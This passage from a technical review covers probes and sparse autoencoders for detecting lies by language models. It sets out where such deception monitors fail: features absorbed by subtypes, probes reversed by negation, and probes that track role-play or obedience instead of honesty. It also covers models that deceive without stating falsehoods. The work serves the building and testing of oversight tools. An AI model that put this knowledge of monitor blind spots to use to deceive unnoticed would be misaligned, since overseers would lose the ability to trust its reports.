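In the example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "lie" feature but not the "sycophantic lie" feature. On a sycophantic lie, the activation is s + u. If the "lie" feature fires, it reconstructs s and leaves an error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2. That extra error can now outweigh the benefit of having one fewer active feature.

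Bussmann and colleagues used five nested dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B. The table compares the resulting autoencoder with a standard one of the same size. Both have an average of 40 active features.

| Measure | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

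Training took about 50% longer, a modest increase given that the method removed most of the absorption, at least for first letters. But the method protects a general feature only if that feature is in a smaller dictionary than the features that might absorb it. First letters matter for much of the general text used for training, but lies by an AI assistant are rare in it, so a "lie" feature might appear only in the largest dictionary, where the nesting gives it no protection.

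Bussmann and colleagues also report large gains on two benchmark measures of how well features isolate concepts. These gains are weaker evidence because Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) that both measures can get worse as an autoencoder trains. Chanin did not examine the absorption rate in that paper.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds in the hierarchy more directly, by assigning features to parents and allowing a feature to fire only if its parent does. This rules out the absorbed solution in the example, because silencing "lie" would also silence "sycophantic lie". During training, the method moves features that never fire to more active parents.

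This rule alone doesn't guarantee a meaningful tree. One parent feature fired on words about time, such as "morning", but a feature beneath it fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent also fired weakly on those two words, which satisfied the rule. Cao and colleagues therefore also check that both the parent's and the child's decoder vectors align with a probe for the child's concept. A weakly firing parent is still a problem for a monitor because its score may not reach the threshold.

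*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces the Matching Pursuit autoencoder, which selects features one at a time, each to account for what the earlier ones missed. Cao and colleagues compared it with three other autoencoder designs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model.

| Design | Absorption | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (k strongest features) | High | Worse than the tree |
| Matryoshka | Low | Worse than the tree |
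| Tree | Low | Second best |
| Matching Pursuit | Highest | Best |

Good reconstruction evidently doesn't mean that general features are complete. The tree has a cost too, since many more of its features never fire.

### Features compared with trained probes

The simplest way to use an autoencoder as a monitor is to pick a feature with a suitable label. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tried this with Gemma Scope on transcripts of a game in which models lied, and on some examples of insider trading. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of the deceptive examples. Only a feature for secrecy activated reliably. Absorption could explain this, but so could the labels, because a feature that activates on texts about deception doesn't necessarily activate when a model is deceiving someone.

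A builder with labeled lies can instead train a probe on all the features together. This can undo absorption, because adding the two absorbed features in the example gives every lie a score of 1. But the training data must include sycophantic lies, because absorption can prevent a probe trained on other lies from detecting them. A difference-of-means probe trained only on other lies puts all its weight on the "lie" feature, so it gives sycophantic lies the same score as honest text. If the probe is trained on the raw activations for the same examples, it learns s and detects both kinds of lie.

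Moustafa and colleagues compared the two inputs on Gemma-2-27B, using the same layer and training data for both. The first two columns give AUROCs for logistic regression trained on other datasets. The last two are for probes trained on part of each test setting, with a follow-up question about deception.

| Setting | Activations | Features | Activations, same setting | Features, same setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
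| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harm pressure, choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The features preserved most of the information about lying but didn't make it easier to use. In the harm-pressure tests, they never raised AUROC by more than 0.01, though Moustafa and colleagues suggest that they helped in some of these tests. On denied knowledge, all seven types of probe had a lower AUROC with features.

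*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found a larger gap between raw activations and sparse autoencoder features. A lie detector trained on 3,250 labeled examples had an AUROC of 0.993 with raw activations and 0.903 with features. Raw activations were also much better with only 300 examples, although one might expect features to help most when labels are scarce.

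Results on related tasks are similar. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoder features help detect harmful requests that differ from the training data. Linear probes did better, and partly for this reason the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether probes could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Probes on raw activations did better within a dataset, while transfer to other datasets was mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding feature-based probes to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve performance.

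Goodfire objects that most such tests use clean labels and data similar to the training set, which may understate the value of features. This is a fair criticism of some tests, but features also didn't help when Smith et al. and Moustafa et al. tested them on unfamiliar data.

A different objection, from the interpretability researcher Marks, is that even a perfect autoencoder might not help a probe to generalise if training merely restricts the probe to a few features. A fairer test would let people choose which features the probe may use, based on their understanding of those features. Yoo and Skapars did something similar with principal components, and found that transfer improved when a language model selected the components. The language model gave its top rating to three of the five components that helped on more than one kind of lie, but to only one of the five that the original probe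 relied on most. It is not yet known whether autoencoder features would work as well.

### Finding kinds of dishonesty that nobody listed

Researchers need examples of a concept to train a probe for it, but they can use an autoencoder to work out what to look for. In an online exchange with Marks, a member of the DeepMind team said that most of the good uses of autoencoders are discovery and generating hypotheses. One example is the "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

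A builder can look for unlisted kinds of dishonesty by comparing the features active in known lies with those active in honest replies to similar prompts. Features that fire on only some of the lies are candidates for subtypes. Absorption can also help identify subtypes. If the main "lie" feature doesn't fire on a lie that a trained probe detects, the features that contribute most along the probe's direction in that reply may represent a specific kind of lie.

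Some subtypes may appear only as combinations of features. Zhang and colleagues found that a feature for forms of "add" and a feature for verbs related to sorting fired together on "add", "insert" and "delete", a group that neither feature isolated. A simple description worked well for 31% of the overlaps they examined. Other overlaps had no clear meaning, even though the features fired together far more often than expected by chance.

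Searching more than one autoencoder is also worthwhile. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that even nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every run, so a subtype missing from one autoencoder may appear in another.

A promising label still needs testing on a wide range of text. One label for Zhang and colleagues' feature for B scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. If a suspected subtype passes such a test, the builder can collect labeled examples of it and train an ordinary linear probe on the activations.

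## Checking that the probe detects dishonesty and not something that accompanies it

A dishonesty probe can score well by detecting something that accompanies dishonesty in its training data, such as role-play, the word "not" or a particular style. Honest text can have these traits too, so they are not subtypes of dishonesty in the concept hierarchy. To find out what the probe detects, a builder has to test it on honest text with the trait and on dishonest text without it.

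This error is more likely with broad concepts because they have no obvious honest counterpart. A builder can compare a forged citation with a real one on the same subject, but no honest example matches dishonesty as a whole that closely. Builders therefore tend to collect lies in whatever way is easiest, often by telling the model to play a deceptive character, and take their honest examples from somewhere else. When the lies all come from role-play, the probe may detect role-play instead of dishonesty.

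### Telling a correlate from a nesting problem

Adding more kinds of lie to the training data doesn't fix this. In the toy model of transfer, all lies share a component of length 1, and each kind has a specific component of length 2. Suppose that role-play adds another perpendicular component of length 2, which every training lie has and no honest training example has. Averaging over kinds shrinks the specific components but leaves the role-play component unchanged. An honest reply in character scores 4, while a new kind of lie told without role-play scores 1. With 16 kinds in training, the AUROC for distinguishing such lies from honest role-play is 0.18. Testing on a kind of lie left out of training wouldn't reveal the fault if those lies were also told in character, because the probe would detect them with an AUROC of 0.94.

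With a nesting problem, by contrast, the probe has learned components specific to the kinds of lie it was trained on. It therefore misses unfamiliar lies but doesn't mistake honest text for them, and training on more kinds helps. A 2-by-2 test can distinguish the two problems. The model makes both true and false statements in each of two settings, as the usual assistant and while playing a character. The table shows idealised scores for four probes.

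| What the probe detects | No role, true | No role, false | In character, true | In character, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only lies told without a role | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken instructions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A builder who takes lies from role-play and honest examples from ordinary chat compares only "no role, true" with "in character, false". A falsehood detector and a role-play detector would both separate those two groups perfectly, so distinguishing the detectors requires the other two columns, "no role, false" and "in character, true". The probe with a nesting problem misses lies told in character but doesn't flag honest replies given in character.

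The last row needs explaining. An ordinary lie breaks the model's standing instruction to be honest. But a model told to play a flat-earther follows its instructions when it says that the Earth is flat and breaks them when it says that the Earth is round. During the role-play, a probe for broken instructions therefore flags the true statement and misses the false one.

### Negation, the oldest example

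In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes, which were small neural networks, to recognise true statements from the activations of LLaMA-30B. The training statements covered topics such as animals and cities, and few contained a negation. The probes were right 81 to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a topic missing from the training data. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the facts without negation and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60%. A probe that detects whether "earth" and "orbits the sun" belong together would make this kind of mistake, since the "not" doesn't change the association.

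In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. A general direction g separates true from false statements of all kinds. A second direction p also separates them, but it reverses when the statement is negated. The difference between the averages for true and false statements is then

- g + p for affirmative statements
- g − p for negated statements

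A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements has the weights g + p. If g and p are perpendicular, its score separates true from false negated statements by

(g + p) · (g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

This is negative when p is longer than g, and the probe then ranks false negated statements as truer than true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels p and leaves g, so the result is still an ordinary linear probe. The abstract of *Truth is Universal* reports 95% accuracy on simple lies and 82% on more complex ones, while an online summary of the paper gives 94% and 95%. In a reply posted with the summary, the summary's author agrees that the general direction needs testing in many more settings.

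Later work supports the repair. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) fitted a direction on affirmative facts in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. This direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but only 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415. If they are equally long, p is about 1.6 times as long as g. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that a general direction fitted on the larger Qwen3-32B perfectly separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated.

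The two-direction explanation may not hold for every model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a weak test, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

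Whether a probe handles negation also depends on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, but in the middle layers the probes handled both simple and negated statements well. The polarity-dependent direction explained about four times as much of the truth-related variation as the general direction at layer 7, and the same amount at layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied. In later layers, the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a stage in the model's processing. Bao and colleagues read the 8B model at about the same depth as Bürger and colleagues, which may be why their probes failed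 on two topics.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2 that together encode truth and polarity. One of them tracks whether a statement would be true without its negation, and this direction could mislead a probe trained on affirmative statements.

### The role-play stress test

Training on both kinds of statement removes only one of the correlates. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, which Bürger also worked on, tests this with 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. They include a conspiracy theorist, a Harry Potter wizard and an astronomer who thinks the Sun orbits the Earth. Each character gets about 100 yes-or-no questions. The experimenters collected a true reply to each question from the usual assistant and a false one from the character, for a total of 8,916 replies from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

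In these data, the instructions alone reveal the label. The experimenters therefore also placed both replies after the character's instructions and, as a control, both after the assistant's. Together, these tests make up the 2-by-2 test. In a further test, the correct answer breaks an instruction and the wrong answer follows it. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets.

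The table gives AUROCs on Llama for eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and for the paper's own. All are linear.

| Training data | Separate instructions | Both in character | Both as assistant | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Apollo Research) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.170 |
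| Role-play with a reason to lie (Apollo Research) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 | 0.956 |
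| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 1.000 |

Most of the probes score well when the two replies come after different instructions. When both replies come after the character's instructions, Apollo Research's instruction probe and Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe drop below 0.5. Both probes do well when both replies come after the assistant's instructions, so their results resemble the "broken instructions" row of the 2-by-2 table. This control also shows that an out-of-place reply isn't enough to make the probes fail, because the character's reply is just as out of place under the assistant's instructions.

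The obedience test supports the same conclusion. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, and the exception also ranks ordinary lies backwards. The test is artificial, and a probe that scores near 0 may still respond to truth, though less strongly than to obedience when the two conflict. But they do conflict whenever someone instructs a model to deceive a third party.

A probe might also be detecting how probable a reply is, rather than whether it is honest. The true reply was the more probable one in 83% of the original pairs, so a probe that detected only probability would have done well on them. In a test where the wrong answer was more probable, the earlier probes had scores ranging from 0.399 to 1.000.

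The new probe is trained on the statements in chat format, both affirmative and negated, and on questions that the model is told to answer wrongly. For example, the model is told to answer every question with "No" and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as honest even though it disobeys the instructions. With the same subject matter, adding these questions raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000 on the obedience test and from 0.885 to 0.975 on replies in character. The second gain is better evidence that the probe detects dishonesty, because the obedience test closely resembles the added training data.

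On Gemma 3, even this probe's AUROC with both replies in character was only 0.693 for the wizard, compared with an average of 0.900. Dishonesty probably has other correlates that nobody has identified, and a probe that passes the tests for several correlates can still fail another test. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the tests of likelihood, obedience and the character's private beliefs, but 0.171 with both replies in character.

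It is debatable whether the wizard is lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as the usual assistant, because users see the same false content either way. Cooney and colleagues require the model to believe the opposite at the time, and warn that role-play may lead it to sincerely adopt the false belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tries to distinguish playing a role from holding its beliefs. The definition matters because a model could deceive a user by adopting the role of someone ignorant. In that case, as Marks and colleagues put it in a passage quoted in *The Geometry of Lies*, "no persona is ever lying". A builder should settle the definition before testing, because a medical assistant that starts talking like a medieval physician needs flagging and a character in an interactive novel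 does not.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

An instruction to lie can also be a correlate of dishonesty, because it matches the label perfectly in much of the available training data. That may be why Luikham's probes transferred better from spontaneous lies to instructed ones than the other way round. The table compares those results with the results for probes trained and tested in the same setting. The third column gives balanced accuracy for distinguishing honest from deceptive replies, and the last three columns give the share of each class that the three-way classifier recognised.

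| Trained on | Tested on | Honest or deceptive | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.98 | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.93 | 93% | 77% | 95% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.89 | 16% | 39% | 100% |

Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the obvious ones. Another suggestion is that the probe relied less on features of the setting because a language model labelled the spontaneous lies by reading the replies. The labels for instructed lies came directly from the prompts, so a probe could reach 100% by detecting the instruction.

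The directions for instructed and spontaneous dishonesty do partly align. At layer 35, the cosine between them, measured on the tokens of the reply, was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.01 by chance. At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were close to chance, and a probe trained there on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53. A monitor for spontaneous lies therefore has to read the reply itself.

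Omission was harder to recognise than fabrication even when the training data matched the test. Unreliable labels may partly explain this, since the language model and a human rater agreed on omission in only 82% of 120 replies. Luikham also planned to study true statements that mislead, but had trouble getting the model to produce them spontaneously.

Falsehood is itself only a correlate of dishonesty. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false. A probe that passes the 2-by-2 test for false statements may therefore miss omission and pragmatic distortion, which need separate tests.

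### A good average with a reversed kind

In this invented example, lying adds 1.08 to a reply's probe score, breaking an instruction adds 1.82, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A white lie does both, so it scores 2.90 higher than an honest reply, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. When the prompt instructs the model to lie in character, a lie gains only 1.08, while an honest reply breaks the instruction and gains 1.82. The lie therefore scores 0.74 lower, and the AUROC is 0.30.

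The table adds two other kinds of lie. Each row compares lies with honest replies to similar prompts, and the threshold flags 1% of those honest replies.

| Kind | Number of lies | AUROC | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lies | 400 | 0.98 | 72% |
| Forged citations | 300 | 0.97 | 63% |
| Withheld warnings | 200 | 0.95 | 50% |
| Lies in character | 100 | 0.30 | 0.1% |
| Average, weighted by number | 1,000 | 0.90 | 58% |

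The probe's average AUROC is 0.90, but it does worse than chance at telling lies in character from honest replies in character. Comparing those lies with honest replies from ordinary chat would hide the problem, because the probe's AUROC is then 0.78. If the builder set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary honest replies, the monitor would flag 11% of the lies in character and 31% of the honest replies in character.

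Something similar happened in a public lie-detection competition, where the combined detector from *The Geometry of Lies* averaged 0.657 over eight datasets but scored 0.189 on one of them.

### An acceptance procedure

Before relying on a probe, a builder can put it through five checks.

1. **Match the honest examples to each kind of lie.** Lies in character need true replies in character, and false denials need honest denials. In the denied-knowledge dataset that *The Geometry of Lies* uses, 125 of 139 lies deny knowing something, compared with 135 of 2,000 honest replies. Simply checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Some random directions do even better, with the top 2.5% scoring above 0.926.

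2. **Use the model's own replies.** Scripted replies are good for diagnosis, because they allow identical wording and every combination in the 2-by-2 test, but the final test should use replies that the model wrote. The builder can sample many replies to the same prompts and keep both honest and dishonest ones. It is also necessary to check that the model knows the truth, for example by asking the same question several times with no incentive to lie. The model's own replies make better training data too. In *The Geometry of Lies*, a probe trained on 3,285 of Llama's own replies averaged 0.100 higher on five test sets than one trained on scripted statements, though the prompts also differed.

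3. **Report the worst kind beside the average.** An AUROC clearly below 0.5 usually means that the probe is following a correlate or a component that points the wrong way for that kind. Moving the threshold won't fix that. The lowest of several noisy results is partly bad luck, so the builder should confirm it on new examples before changing the training data. The leave-one-kind-out test gives a second worst case, for kinds that nobody listed.

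4. **Measure recall at a fixed false positive rate.** The truth direction in *Social Priors* had a median AUROC of 0.96 across 15 models, but its median recall (the share caught) was 50% at a 1% false positive rate and 76% at 5%. The builder should fix the threshold on separate honest data, then report how often it flags both ordinary traffic and the matched honest replies. The rate on ordinary traffic determines the reviewers' workload, and the rate on matched replies can expose a correlate.

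5. **Repeat the checks whenever the model is retrained.** Retraining doesn't always harm a probe. The direction in *Social Priors* came from the original Qwen3-32B and still worked on simple statements after fine-tuning. But Ying and colleagues found that chat training can weaken transfer to sycophantic lies, and Cooney and colleagues found a larger effect. When a prompt told the model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, their "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Across models fine-tuned to hide this or other things, the median was 0.65, even though they trained a new probe for each model. Refitting the probe is therefore not enough. The builder also needs to collect new replies, because the retrained model may lie in different situations or believe different things.
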